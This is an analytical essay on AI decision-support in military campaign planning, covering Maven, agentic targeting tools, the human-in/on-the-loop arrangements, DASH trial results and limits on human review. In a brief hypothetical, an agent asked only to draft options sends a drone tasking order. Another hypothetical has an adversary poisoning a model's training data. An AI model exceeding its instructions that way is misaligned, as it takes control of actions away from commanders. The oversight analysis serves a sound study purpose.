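# Trust and human control of military AI at the operational level of war, and what happens when the AI is compromised

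## Campaign command, AI tools and the human loop

The operational level of war is the level at which commanders plan and run campaigns. It links tactics, the fighting of particular battles, to strategy, the pursuit of a nation's aims. A headquarters at this level may direct land, sea and air forces across a region for months. Several armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) in this work, chiefly for speed. Much of the public evidence concerns the Maven Smart System, a platform that Palantir develops for the US government. By March 2026 every US combatant command, the kind of headquarters that runs operations in a region, was using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

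Officials maintain that people still make the decisions. That claim is hard to assess because the software shapes what people see before they decide, and because an enemy who understands this has a strong reason to tamper with the software.

### One campaign at three levels

The operational level entered US Army doctrine in the 1982 edition of the Army's operations manual. LeFever (2020), in *Levels of Failure*, a paper for the Marine Corps Command and Staff College, argues that officers have stretched the three-level scheme beyond linking battles to military strategy and now use it to explain how battles serve national policy, which it does badly. The scheme is still useful for working out who in a command decides what.

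The countries, forces and numbers in this example are invented. Arden has seized the northern province of its neighbour, Belmar. A coalition wants to restore the border without widening the war. This is the strategic aim. The coalition's joint headquarters has forty days to land three brigades at two ports, supply them along one railway and one coast road, and wear down Arden's army by striking its missile launchers, fuel depots and bridges. Planning and directing this campaign is the operational level of war. Tactics begins when a battery fires on a bridge or a company fights for a village. The headquarters decides whether the bridge should be destroyed at all, given that its own brigades will want to cross it in week five.

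The parts of such a campaign depend on each other. The Department of the Army's *FM 3-0 Operations* (2022) says that enemy action can disrupt units at their home bases, at the ports and in transit, so that they arrive piecemeal. If Arden's missiles close one port for a week, the supply plan and the list of targets worth hitting first both change.

If the headquarters' software proposes fifty targets a day to the staff, it will make 2,000 proposals in forty days, all from the same models and data. A fault in how it ranks targets can therefore affect all of them, whereas a faulty seeker in one missile spoils only one shot.

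### Where AI enters the staff's work

The staff first has to know what is where, and two kinds of AI help with this. Image recognition uses a model trained on example pictures to find and label objects in drone video or satellite imagery. In Maven, a possible target appears inside a yellow box on the screen, and analysts are responsible for checking the label, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. Data fusion combines reports from different sources on one map, such as a radar return, an intercepted radio call and a drone image that may all come from a single launcher. US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the Maven project, recalled that staffs used to spend 97 percent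 of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it.

These tools go wrong in different ways. Image recognition may mistake a milk tanker for a launcher. Even when every label is correct, fusion may count one launcher three times or attach the intercepted call to the wrong truck.

Once it has a picture of the situation, the staff compares courses of action, the candidate plans from which the commander chooses. In the Belmar campaign, one plan might open both ports at once, while another secures the southern port first and sends everything north by rail. Language models, which learn from large amounts of text and respond in ordinary prose, are mainly used at this stage. According to CSIS, Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief, told the journalist Katrina Manson that these models help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop possible courses of action.

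A language-model agent can also use other software and carry out a chain of steps, such as searching a database and drafting an option, without a person prompting each one. In June 2026 the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, announced such a system in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". Much of the public evidence on these planning tools comes from official announcements, former officials, and Palantir's own documents and demonstrations, so it is a better guide to what the tools are for than to how well they work.

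Allocating forces is an optimisation problem. Software scores the possible assignments against a goal and a set of limits, then ranks them. Maven ranks the aircraft or other weapons available for a strike, and its users can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The platform also takes in logistics and supply-chain data, according to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*, which relays reporting by the trade outlet DefenseScoop.

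An officer who reads a software ranking of strike options may never see the judgements built into it. In an invented example, a jet could reach an Arden launcher in 5 minutes but would leave a supply convoy without cover, while a drone would need 12 minutes and leave nothing exposed. The software scores each option by minutes to strike plus a penalty, *p*, for uncovering the convoy, and the lowest score wins. The jet scores 5 + *p* and the drone scores 12, so the jet comes first whenever *p* is below 7. Whoever set *p* decided, perhaps months earlier, how many minutes of delay to accept to keep the convoy covered.

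All of these tools are used in the targeting cycle, which includes finding a target, approving the strike, carrying it out and assessing the result. In one interface, a Maven user can pick a detected target, compare the available weapons, order the strike and watch its effects. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the same work used to take eight or nine systems. Targeting also sets priorities for collecting information, according to the Department of the Army's manual. A poor ranking can therefore later send drones to look in the wrong places.

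The gains in speed look large. The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran, which CSIS puts at ten times what was possible before the system existed. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) cites defense officials' figure of more than 2,000 in the first 96 hours. Stanley (2026) testified to Congress that the total reached upwards of 13,000 within weeks and that targeting timelines had shrunk "from days into seconds". That phrase fits the production of options much better than the whole cycle, since an aircraft still has to fly to the target. In an earlier exercise series, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed decisions up without loss of rigour, but these figures do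 not show whether rigour was maintained, because they count targets and staff, and the count of targets struck includes the mistaken ones.

The military case for such speed usually rests on an idea of John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who in the early 1970s described combat as a repeating cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Orienting means fitting observed events into an understanding of the situation. Acting changes the situation, which starts the cycle again. The side that completes the cycle faster can act before its opponent has made sense of the previous move, so the opponent keeps responding to a situation that no longer exists. In the Belmar campaign, a headquarters that finds and strikes a launcher in ten minutes can hit it before a crew that needs fifteen minutes can pack up and move. But the advantage also depends on orienting correctly, because a staff that works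 quickly from a false picture of the situation takes the wrong action sooner. AI now supplies a good part of that picture.

### Who starts a strike and who can stop it

Discussions of human control usually sort systems by where a person stands in relation to the decision "loop". The differences are easiest to see in a single strike. In this example, an Arden missile launcher has halted beside a farm road, and an armed coalition drone is overhead.

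With a human in the loop, the software identifies the launcher and proposes an attack, which an officer must approve before it begins. With a human on the loop, the system begins the attack by itself while the officer watches and can cancel it. With a human out of the loop, a commander activates the drone over the area, and it later finds and attacks the launcher with nobody able to intervene.

| Arrangement | Who starts the attack | Who can stop it | If the officer does nothing |
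|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | The officer, by approving | The officer, by withholding approval | No strike |
| Human on the loop | The system | The officer, by cancelling in time | The strike goes ahead |
| Human out of the loop | The system, once a commander has activated it | Nobody | The strike goes ahead |

The last column matters most in practice because officers get tired and radio links fail. If an officer must approve each attack, distraction makes the coalition miss a target, but if the weapon attacks unless the officer cancels, the same distraction removes the only check. An officer who watches twelve drones with three seconds to cancel each attack is on the loop in name only. Human Rights Watch (2013) made this point early on, and counts a weapon as fully autonomous when the person on the loop can supervise it so little that it is effectively an out-of-the-loop weapon.

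### Weapons, and tools that release no weapon

US policy uses different terms, based on who selects the target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, is meant to engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. An officer who sends a missile against the launcher on the farm road is using a semi-autonomous weapon. If the same officer sends a drone to attack any launcher of that model within twenty kilometres, the weapon is autonomous.

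The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a briefing for members of Congress, pairs semi-autonomous weapons with a human in the loop, supervised autonomous weapons with a human on the loop, and fully autonomous weapons with a human out of the loop. The pairing is loose, because semi-autonomous weapons include "fire and forget" missiles, which home in by themselves after launch. A person can be in the loop for such a weapon and still be unable to call it back.

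Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, considers the lack of agreement about what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap. US officials were revising the directive in September 2026, according to *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian news report in Adevărul that relays Washington Post reporting.

Most of the AI in a campaign headquarters falls outside both weapon categories. A decision-support system gathers information, ranks targets or proposes plans for a person to decide on, and does not release a weapon. Directive 3000.09 excludes systems that are not weapon systems. It covers software that cues and prioritises targets when that software is part of a weapon, but on a plain reading it does not cover a separate planning tool that does the same job.

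Yet such a tool can determine who is struck. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the coalition's sensors produce 400 possible targets on one day of the Belmar campaign. The software ranks them and shows the staff the top 50. Officers examine each of these carefully, reject 20 and approve 30. A human has approved every strike, but the ranking has excluded the other 350 possible targets without anyone reviewing them. If the ranking rule were changed to favour fuel depots over launchers, the same officers, working just as carefully, would see a different 50, and different people would be bombed.

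Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Losing the Loop* that a system that filters, ranks and frames information partly determines the decision before a person makes it. Their essay does not measure how strong this effect is. The Department of War says Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and leaves commanders in charge of every decision. Both accounts can be true, because a commander can have full authority over the options on the screen but no control over which options the system left out. The information an officer uses to check an option may also come from the same software, so if the fused map has attached the wrong radio call to a truck, that call will look like confirmation.

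### Error, overreach and compromise

When the headquarters discovers that a recommendation was bad, it needs to know what kind of failure occurred, because different failures need different remedies. Three cases from the Belmar campaign can begin with the same alert.

In the first case, the image model labels a milk tanker as a missile launcher because the two look alike from above at dusk. This is an honest error, because the system was doing its assigned task and nobody interfered. In the second, the tanker really is a launcher, but an agent told only to draft options has also sent a tasking order that moves a drone into position. The agent has exceeded its instructions, which is not excused by the label being correct. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reports continuing concern about the power and governance of such agents.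 In the third, Arden has altered the data that the model learned from, so that real launchers pass as farm vehicles and milk tankers rise up the list. The system is compromised, meaning that an adversary has changed its data, model, software or inputs so that its outputs serve the adversary or are no longer reliable.

AI tools can contribute to serious failures without any sabotage. The US military came close to boarding a Chinese merchant ship after analysts came to believe it was carrying nuclear parts for Iran. They had relied on an AI system that drew on both intercepted signals and public sources. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* cites the case as a danger of mixing data from different sources, which makes it an honest error. If someone had planted the misleading data, the analysts might have seen exactly the same report.

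Directive 3000.09 does not make this distinction. Its definition of "failure" covers human error and coding mistakes as well as enemy cyber-attacks, decoys and infiltration of the supply chain. That is reasonable for a weapon designer, because the missile must not hit the wrong truck whatever the cause. A commander running a campaign does need the distinction, because the remedies differ. After an honest error, the staff can correct the model or stop using it at dusk. After overreach, they can take away the agent's permission to send orders. After a compromise, neither remedy is enough, because an opponent chooses the failures and can adapt to the fix. Honest errors occur wherever the model happens to be weak, but Arden can hold its corruption back until week five, when the brigades reach the bridge.

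## Choosing which campaign decisions to hand to AI

A headquarters can have AI draft options while officers make every decision, or it can let the AI make some decisions itself and act on them. Armed forces have several reasons to move towards the second option: fast opponents, more data than a staff can read, too few people to read it, and radio links that an enemy can jam.

The daily air plan illustrates the first three. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, traces how a US air headquarters decides which targets its aircraft will strike on a given day. Over 72 hours, planners turn the commander's guidance into a ranked target list, match each target to a weapon and an aircraft, allocate crews, escorts and refuelling tankers, and issue the orders. They do much of this in spreadsheets and slides that soon become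 inconsistent with each other. A planner with an old copy may send aircraft against a site that colleagues have since moved to the no-strike list.

The target list closes 36 hours before the flying day. Adding a target after that means pulling an aircraft off another mission, which changes the escorts and tankers and then other parts of the plan. One of the study's two authors saw this repeatedly frustrate General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Parcel companies solve a similar scheduling problem by algorithm every day. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco estimate that software could cut allocation from 12 to 18 hours to a few hours, including human review, though nobody has built the system. They also expect software to be highly valuable for drawing up the target list and writing the orders, but they would leave the choice of weapon for each target to experienced people.

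Jamming is a good reason to move decisions away from headquarters, but it is a reason to give them to a machine only where nobody is at the far end of the link, as with a drone. In the invented Belmar campaign, suppose Arden cuts the link between the coalition's headquarters and a brigade ashore. Any supply plan that needs the headquarters' approval now stops. Software travelling with the brigade could go on planning, but the brigade's officers could also approve a new plan on the spot.

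### Dividing the plan by function

Davis (2022), in *Artificial intelligence at the operational level of war*, proposes dividing operational planning into its component functions and giving each one to a narrow AI, a system that does a single kind of task. Each function would be small enough for a machine to handle, and people would keep oversight of the decisions that the machines support. He argues that the United States needs AI at this level as well as in tactics to gain its full advantage over near-peer opponents.

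US doctrine lists seven joint functions: command and control, information, intelligence, fires (strikes by artillery, missiles and aircraft), movement and manoeuvre, protection, and sustainment. The Belmar headquarters might divide its AI in a similar way, with one system to plan strikes, another to plan supply and a third to schedule the landings. This would let a supply officer, who knows what a sensible supply plan looks like, judge the supply tool's output. It would also let the headquarters test or switch off one tool without losing the rest.

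But the functions use the same trucks, roads and days. Suppose the coalition has 90 trucks, the best strike plan uses 60 of them to carry shells, and the best supply plan uses 70 to carry fuel and food. Either plan would work alone, but together they need 130 trucks.

The staff could let either strikes or supply claim trucks first from the 90 available. To compare the results, it scores each plan in points of progress towards the commander's aim. Each successive ten trucks add 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 points for strikes, and 14, 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 for supply. If strikes go first, they take 60 trucks and earn 42 points, and the remaining 30 trucks earn 36 for supply, a total of 78. The total is also 78 if supply goes first. It would be better to deduct 5 points from each plan for every ten trucks it uses, so that each keeps only the trucks that add more than that. The strike plan then uses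 40 trucks and the supply plan uses 50, and together they earn 86 points before the deduction.

The work can still be divided among separate tools that share a resource, provided that someone sets a price or a quota for that resource. Setting a price, however, requires scoring shells and fuel on a single scale, which the separate tools cannot do. The number of points each is worth is a command decision made outside all of the narrow systems, like the strike ranking's penalty for leaving a convoy uncovered.

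Other interactions can't be quantified. A strike tool designed to isolate Arden's army will rank a bridge as a high-priority target even though the coalition needs that bridge in week five. The staff can write a rule that protects the bridge, but only if somebody foresees the conflict. Seven functions make 21 pairs, and there may be an unnoticed conflict of this kind in each pair.

The US Army's success with Maven has led to a real case of this difficulty. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that faster artillery targeting will use up the guns' ammunition unless resupply speeds up too, and resupply relies on unit reports that have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Faster targeting has therefore moved the delay to resupply, where the data are worse. They propose extending Maven so that planned strikes, ammunition counts and truck routes are all in a single system. This handles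 interactions between functions better than separate tools do, but it also makes more of the campaign depend on one system.

The US Air Force is trying a middle course. In a July 2026 experiment, it connected tools from competing companies through an "orchestrator", government-owned software that lets them work side by side (Henley, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*). The experiment showed that separate tools can connect to a common system. It is harder to tell whether the plans they produce fit together, and the Air Force's account includes no figures on this.

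Davis's proposal therefore works as a way to divide the computing. But human oversight has to do more than he asks of it, because an officer who checks each function separately will approve both a strike on the bridge and a crossing of it on the same afternoon. Mathias (2020), an Air National Guard major, suggested adding a cell of AI specialists to joint staffs to work across all seven functions. He meant the cell to spread good practice, but it could also look for conflicts between the tools.

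### What trials of AI planners have found

The most complete public figures on AI-made plans come from DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of short Air Force experiments in Las Vegas. After the first experiment, in 2025, the Air Force claimed that AI had made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than people made.

DASH 2, held later that summer, dealt with picking the best available weapon for an identified target, the task that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would leave to experienced people. Six industry teams and one from the host laboratory watched crews work without software, built tools in two weeks, and compared crews working alone with crews using the tools. Henley, who writes for the public affairs office of the wing that hosts the experiments, reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that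 the tools made recommendations in under ten seconds, generated 30 times as many options, and had accuracy "on par with human performance". Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem.

Major General Robert Claude, who works on the programme, was less enthusiastic. He told reporters that people had produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the software ten in about eight seconds, but that some of the software's plans would not have worked, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). His example, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan to use an infrared-homing weapon without allowing for cloud, which would look right to anyone who did not consider the weather.

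Even the gain in speed depends on how it is measured. Collins (2026) reports in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* that Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, put the gain at 16 times. Breaking Defense compared plans per second and got 400 times. Dividing 16 minutes by eight seconds gives 120 times. The last two figures leave out the time an officer needs to find the infrared weapon among the ten proposals.

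DASH 3 moved on to larger problems, such as choosing a bomber's route and arranging its refuelling, escorts and jamming support, or moving aircraft to another base. American, Canadian and British operators worked with seven development teams. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software took under a minute and that 97 percent of the best machine solutions were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and only 48 percent of their options met that standard. The organisers also saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output presented as fact.

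The gap between 97 and 48 percent is between the best machine results and typical human ones. Henley does not give the number of plans, an average score for all the tools, or the test that a plan had to pass. The software had mishandled cloud in DASH 2, but the DASH 3 simulation could not fully model weather, and people added effects such as closed airfields by hand. The high score is therefore weak evidence that the developers had fixed the earlier fault. One American operator described some of the outputs as "80% solutions", useful as a foundation. Across the whole series, the tools already seem to produce good drafts very quickly, at least on problems that fit the simulation.

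All of these were battle-management problems, which a crew can work through in minutes. Trials closer to campaign planning have produced options but few measurements. In November 2025 US Space Command gathered more than 70 leaders to work on its 2026 campaign order with AI. *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning* (Oxford, 2026) describes four teams, each considering the command's role from a different angle. The teams used three AI tools between them and switched after the first day. Staff gave the tools doctrine and manuals, then checked the output. The organisers wanted to improve human-machine teamwork and work out rules for using AI in planning, so the event was more a rehearsal than a test of accuracy.

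Thunderforge is the programme aimed most directly at the operational level. It is meant to help with "campaign development, theater-wide resource allocation, and strategic assessment" for the US commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific, Defense One (2025) reported when the Pentagon hired Scale AI to build it. The system combines language models with simulations and wargames in which software agents play the roles. In May 2025 Indo-Pacific Command was about to use it in the Pacific Sentry exercise to simulate and assess courses of action, according to a later report by Defense One (2025). No measured results appear to be public. The strongest measured results for AI therefore come from the smallest problems, and the case for delegating campaign-level decisions still rests largely on extrapolating from them.

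### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

US planners, meanwhile, expect AI to play a larger role. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures US forces use to decide what to strike. It did not announce the revision, and the document is unclassified but not public. The details come from Bloomberg News, which reviewed the text, in a report carried by NDTV.

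A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as human in the loop and anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" (human on the loop). It gives speed as the reason, and adds that faster wars and opponents' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", a step beyond monitoring. An opponent's planners could reason the same way about the United States, and each side's preparations would then confirm the other's forecast.

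The doctrine itself warns that AI-enhanced decisions raise "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and call for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it does not supply them. It also says that forces must avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. An appendix on earlier attempts to automate targeting adds that automation is no substitute for human thinking, and that commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing whatever tool they use.

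Asked about the revision, a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official was describing the present and the new chapter describes a possible future, so the two do not directly contradict each other. But the official's statement covers only "critical" decisions. If moving a surveillance drone or rerouting a convoy does not count as critical, software could do both unsupervised and the statement would still be true. Yet the drone's new position affects which targets the staff considers.

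The revision also has new material on reducing civilian harm. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, it came weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab that killed an estimated 120 children, though it is unclear whether the text draws on the Iran war. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that more AI could help reduce civilian harm. Software might compare each proposed target with public maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. This is one of the safer tasks to delegate, because a false alarm takes an officer only a few minutes to check. It stops being safe if the staff treats the absence of a flag as clearance to strike.

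### Judgment, and the reply from speed

The main objection to wider delegation is that commanding a campaign takes a kind of judgment that machines lack. Johnson (2022) makes this case using John Boyd's decision cycle. He argues that the orienting step draws on perception, emotion and rules of thumb, and that war is full of novelty and uncertainty. He also cites Carl von Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian theorist, who wrote of the "military genius" that lets a commander see what matters amid confusion. Johnson adds the idea of mission command, the practice of telling subordinates the aim and leaving the method to them. He concludes that AI cannot reliably complement people in understanding the strategic environment, let alone replace them. He expects human involvement to matter more as forces come to depend on AI at every level, and he doubts that confining automation to tactics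 would contain its effects.

Mission command best illustrates the argument. Suppose a coalition brigade has orders to hold a railway junction for three days so that supply trains can pass, and on the first evening Arden blows up the line further north. A brigade commander who knows the purpose of the order sees that the junction no longer matters and asks for a new task, or finds one. Software with the goal of holding the junction will still plan to defend it, however well it does the planning.

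The DASH results count against the broadest form of Johnson's claim, because operators found the tools a useful complement on problems with a stated aim. The results don't test the narrower form, because each plan was judged against an aim that people had already chosen. Nobody tested whether the software would notice that the aim had stopped making sense. Language models have also improved a great deal since 2022, so claims about what AI cannot do need checking against current models.

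Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen make a similar criticism of narrow AI in particular. According to The Daily Beast's *The Military's Recruitment of AI Has Already Begun*, they think it would be a mistake to build a tool that allocates the means of winning a war, because narrow AI does not reason in the way command decisions require. If they are right, Davis's scheme has a basic flaw, because dividing a campaign into problems small enough for a machine removes the part that needed a commander.

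Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay reach a related conclusion from economics in Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war*. They treat AI as an easy way to get predictions, which fill in missing information from the available data. A decision also needs judgment, which is knowing how much each outcome matters. When prediction becomes easier, people use more of it, and the data and judgment that go with it become more valuable. In the truck example, the software can forecast the effect of every extra truckload, but each forecast is useless until someone has decided how much fuel a shell is worth. In their subtitle, they call human judgment both "an organizational strength and a strategic liability", since an enemy who sees what the system depends on will attack it there.

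In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), Lindsay gives another reason to doubt that success in business will carry over to war, arguing that commercial AI benefits from supportive institutions that may be missing there. A parcel company's algorithm works with known addresses and roads that are not under attack. The comparison with air planning holds for scheduling aircraft, which involves the force's own resources, but it is much weaker for choosing targets, which can move, hide and imitate one another.

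Giving AI the work of missing staff also has risks. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that capable software may lead commanders to underestimate how many people and how much time the remaining judgments need. A headquarters that cuts staff because it has capable software is less able to cope when that software fails, and it cannot rebuild a planning team in the middle of a campaign.

Advocates of delegation reply that people may decide too slowly to affect the outcome. Tadross and Jonker (2026), in *Securing America’s Decision Advantage*, write for Scale AI, which sells such systems. They complain that US operational plans take two years to write and are often obsolete by the time they are printed, while a war with China might allow less than two days. They compare the side with AI agents to a chess player who makes three moves for each of the opponent's, and expect people to shift from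 being in the loop to being on the loop.

Their complaint about the two-year plan is a good argument for faster drafting. The chess comparison is less convincing, because a campaign decision, unlike a chess move, has to wait for trucks, ships and aircraft. The time saved also depends on which step the software speeds up. In a hypothetical strike, the staff needs 16 minutes to produce options, as people did in DASH 2, an officer needs 5 minutes to approve one, and the aircraft takes 25 minutes to arrive, for a total of 46 minutes. Software that drafts the options in seconds cuts the total to about 30 minutes, and removing the officer as well cuts it to about 25. Faster drafting therefore provides roughly three quarters of the possible saving, with an officer still approving the strike.

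The argument from speed is much stronger when the whole event lasts seconds. Since the 1980s the US air defence systems Patriot and Aegis have been able to engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators switch that mode on, because an attack may leave no time to approve each shot. Few campaign decisions have to be made that quickly. Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 raised the opposite worry, that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

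### Rating three functions

Both arguments are right about some decisions, so a command has to consider each kind of decision separately when choosing whether to hand it to AI. The choice depends mostly on how much time is available, whether the action can be reversed, how good the data is, and how easily a person can check the result.

If an officer has time to check a proposal before the decision is due, the system should wait for the officer's approval, because waiting loses nothing. If there isn't time, the system may act first while a person watches, but only if that person would notice a mistake and reverse it before the harm becomes permanent. If neither condition holds, the default is still to require approval and accept some missed opportunities. Poor data weaken every part of this rule, because checking a proposal against false information takes just as long and doesn't show whether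 the proposal is sound.

The following ratings apply the rule to the Belmar campaign, with invented times throughout.

| Function | Time available | Reversibility | Quality of data | Ease of checking | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply routing | 5 minutes | High: trucks can turn back | Good on the coalition's trucks, weaker on stocks and damaged roads | Slow beforehand, easy once trucks move | On the loop, within limits |
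| Force allocation | 12 hours | Partial: high until ships sail | Good on the coalition's forces, poor on Arden's | Easy to see if a plan is feasible, hard to see if it is wise | In the loop |
| Target selection | 10 minutes to a day | None after impact | Poor: Arden hides and deceives | Hard | In the loop |

*Supply routing.* When shelling closes the coast road, convoys need new routes within 5 minutes or they will queue in the open. An officer would need 15 minutes to check each route, which is too slow. But trackers on the trucks show a wrong turn within 10 minutes, and the brigade they supply has three hours of fuel, so an officer watching the convoys can correct a mistake long before it does lasting damage. The system can therefore reroute convoys without prior approval, but only on roads that the staff has already cleared as safe. It should need an officer's approval for any route within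 range of Arden's rockets, because the officer can't correct the mistake once a convoy is destroyed.

*Force allocation.* The plan for the next day's aircraft and landings is due in 12 hours, and the staff needs three hours to review it, so there is no reason to let the system act before that review. Software can draft several plans and confirm that each has enough ships and fuel. Officers should spend the three hours examining whether a plan serves the campaign and the weights used to rank the plans.

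*Target selection.* A fuel depot does not move, so an officer has a full day to check it, and requiring approval does not risk losing the target. The coalition has only 10 minutes to strike a mobile launcher before its crew drives off, but an officer needs 20 to be sure that the vehicle is not a milk tanker. Having the officer monitor the AI instead of approving each strike would not help, because the missile would land before anyone noticed an error. Under the rule, the officer keeps the decision, even though some launchers escape.

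A supporter of delegation can fairly object that an escaped launcher may fire on the port and kill coalition soldiers. To put this in numbers, let *e* be the chance that the software has misidentified the vehicle, and let a wrongful strike do *w* times as much harm as a correct one does good. Automatic strikes then do more good than harm on average when 1 − *e* is greater than *w* × *e*, or when *e* is below 1/(1 + *w*). If *w* is 10, the threshold is about 9 percent, so a tool that made errors 5 percent of the time in trials would pass.

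That is the strongest argument for letting the machine shoot, and it depends on two numbers that the machine cannot provide. Somebody has to choose *w*, which weighs civilian lives against military gain, and the law limits that choice. The error rate, *e*, comes from trials, and Arden has a strong incentive to raise it. If Arden's deception raises it from 5 to 30 percent, the average strike does far more harm than good, and the software keeps striking at the same pace. An officer who examines each case has at least a chance of noticing the change.

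The ratings can also change during a campaign. Supply routing qualifies for an on-the-loop arrangement because somebody is watching the trackers. If Arden jams the trackers, the software keeps sending out convoys but the watcher sees nothing, so the person is now out of the loop even though nobody decided that. The headquarters needs to decide beforehand what happens then. It might restrict convoys to the last routes an officer saw, or hand the decision to the nearest brigade's supply officer.

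## Giving human reviewers enough time, information and authority

An officer at the Belmar headquarters reviews force allocation and target choices, and no strike goes ahead without the officer's approval. This protects people only if the officer rejects bad proposals. An officer who approves everything delays strikes slightly but doesn't prevent any. According to Oliverio, witnesses at the September 2026 hearing in Washington told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control.

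### What a reviewer needs to stop a bad strike

Suppose the software proposes a strike on a fuel depot that Arden's army sold to a farm cooperative two years ago. The officer needs enough time to check whether the label is still correct. The officer also needs evidence from outside the system, because the map, the label and the written summary all draw on one outdated record. A recent photograph would show tractors in the yard. It also helps to know the system's limits, since an officer who knows that the software ignores the age of its records will check the date first. The officer must also have the authority to refuse the strike, and be able to do so without losing a promotion.

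Reviewers stop a bad strike only if they have enough time, have evidence against it, recognise the problem and refuse, so the chance of stopping it is the product of the chances at each step. In an invented example, 100 bad proposals reach the reviewers. They have enough time for 80 percent of them, and independent evidence against the proposal in half of those cases. With both, they recognise the problem 80 percent of the time, and when they do, they refuse 75 percent of the time. They therefore stop 24 of the 100 (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.24). Giving them enough time for every case would raise that to 30, but giving them independent evidence in every case would raise it to 48. Hiring more reviewers may therefore help less than giving reviewers independent evidence, if they all rely on the same display.

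Each gap tends to leave traces in a headquarters' own records.

| What the reviewer lacks | How it shows in the records |
|---|---|
| Time | Minutes per case fall as the queue grows, and approvals come in rapid runs |
| Independent evidence | Officers approve targets without opening anything outside the system |
| Knowledge of the system's limits | Officers refuse no more often at dusk, when the image model does badly, than at noon |
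| Authority to refuse | Superiors overrule most refusals, or the same target goes to a second officer until one approves |
| Freedom from penalty | Refusals drop after an officer who refused loses a post, or after the command sets a daily quota of strikes |

These signs can have innocent explanations. A rapid run of approvals may cover forty trucks in one depot, so an auditor has to read some of the cases as well as count them. The auditor also needs records that show whether AI was involved. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, recounts that when people pressed the US government about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Department of War replied that it could not determine whether AI had played a part. Without such records, nobody can compare how officers treat proposals from software with how they treat proposals from colleagues.

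US forces nearly boarded a Chinese merchant ship because of an AI error, which shows how much independent evidence matters. An analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence reports on the ship's cargo, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, the kind that military officials trust, according to 24ur's *CNN*, a Slovene account of the American network's investigation. NDTV's *How An AI-Generated Intelligence Report Almost Triggered US-China War* reports that aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the underlying information, found the error and called off the operation. The check worked because officials went back to the source material and had the power to stop the boarding. But it came very late, and neither account mentions a routine step that required it.

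### A day's supply of review time

Time is the easiest of these conditions to calculate. If the Belmar headquarters has 20 reviewers who each work 8 hours, it has 20 × 8 × 60 = 9,600 minutes of review a day. That allows 9.6 minutes per target if the software proposes 1,000 targets a day, but only 1.9 minutes if it proposes 5,000. To spend 9.6 minutes on each of 5,000 targets, the headquarters would need 100 reviewers, and training another 80 would take longer than generating the 4,000 extra proposals.

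Even these figures are generous, because they leave no time for breaks or for consulting a colleague, and they assume that proposals arrive evenly through the day. If one satellite pass produces 500 proposals that the staff must settle within two hours, the 20 reviewers have 2,400 minutes between them, or 4.8 minutes per proposal.

If every target needs the 20 minutes that an officer took to tell a launcher from a milk tanker, the reviewers can check only 480 of the 1,000 targets proposed each day. The headquarters can add reviewers, cut the number of proposals, vary the depth of review by risk, or approve whole classes of target in advance.

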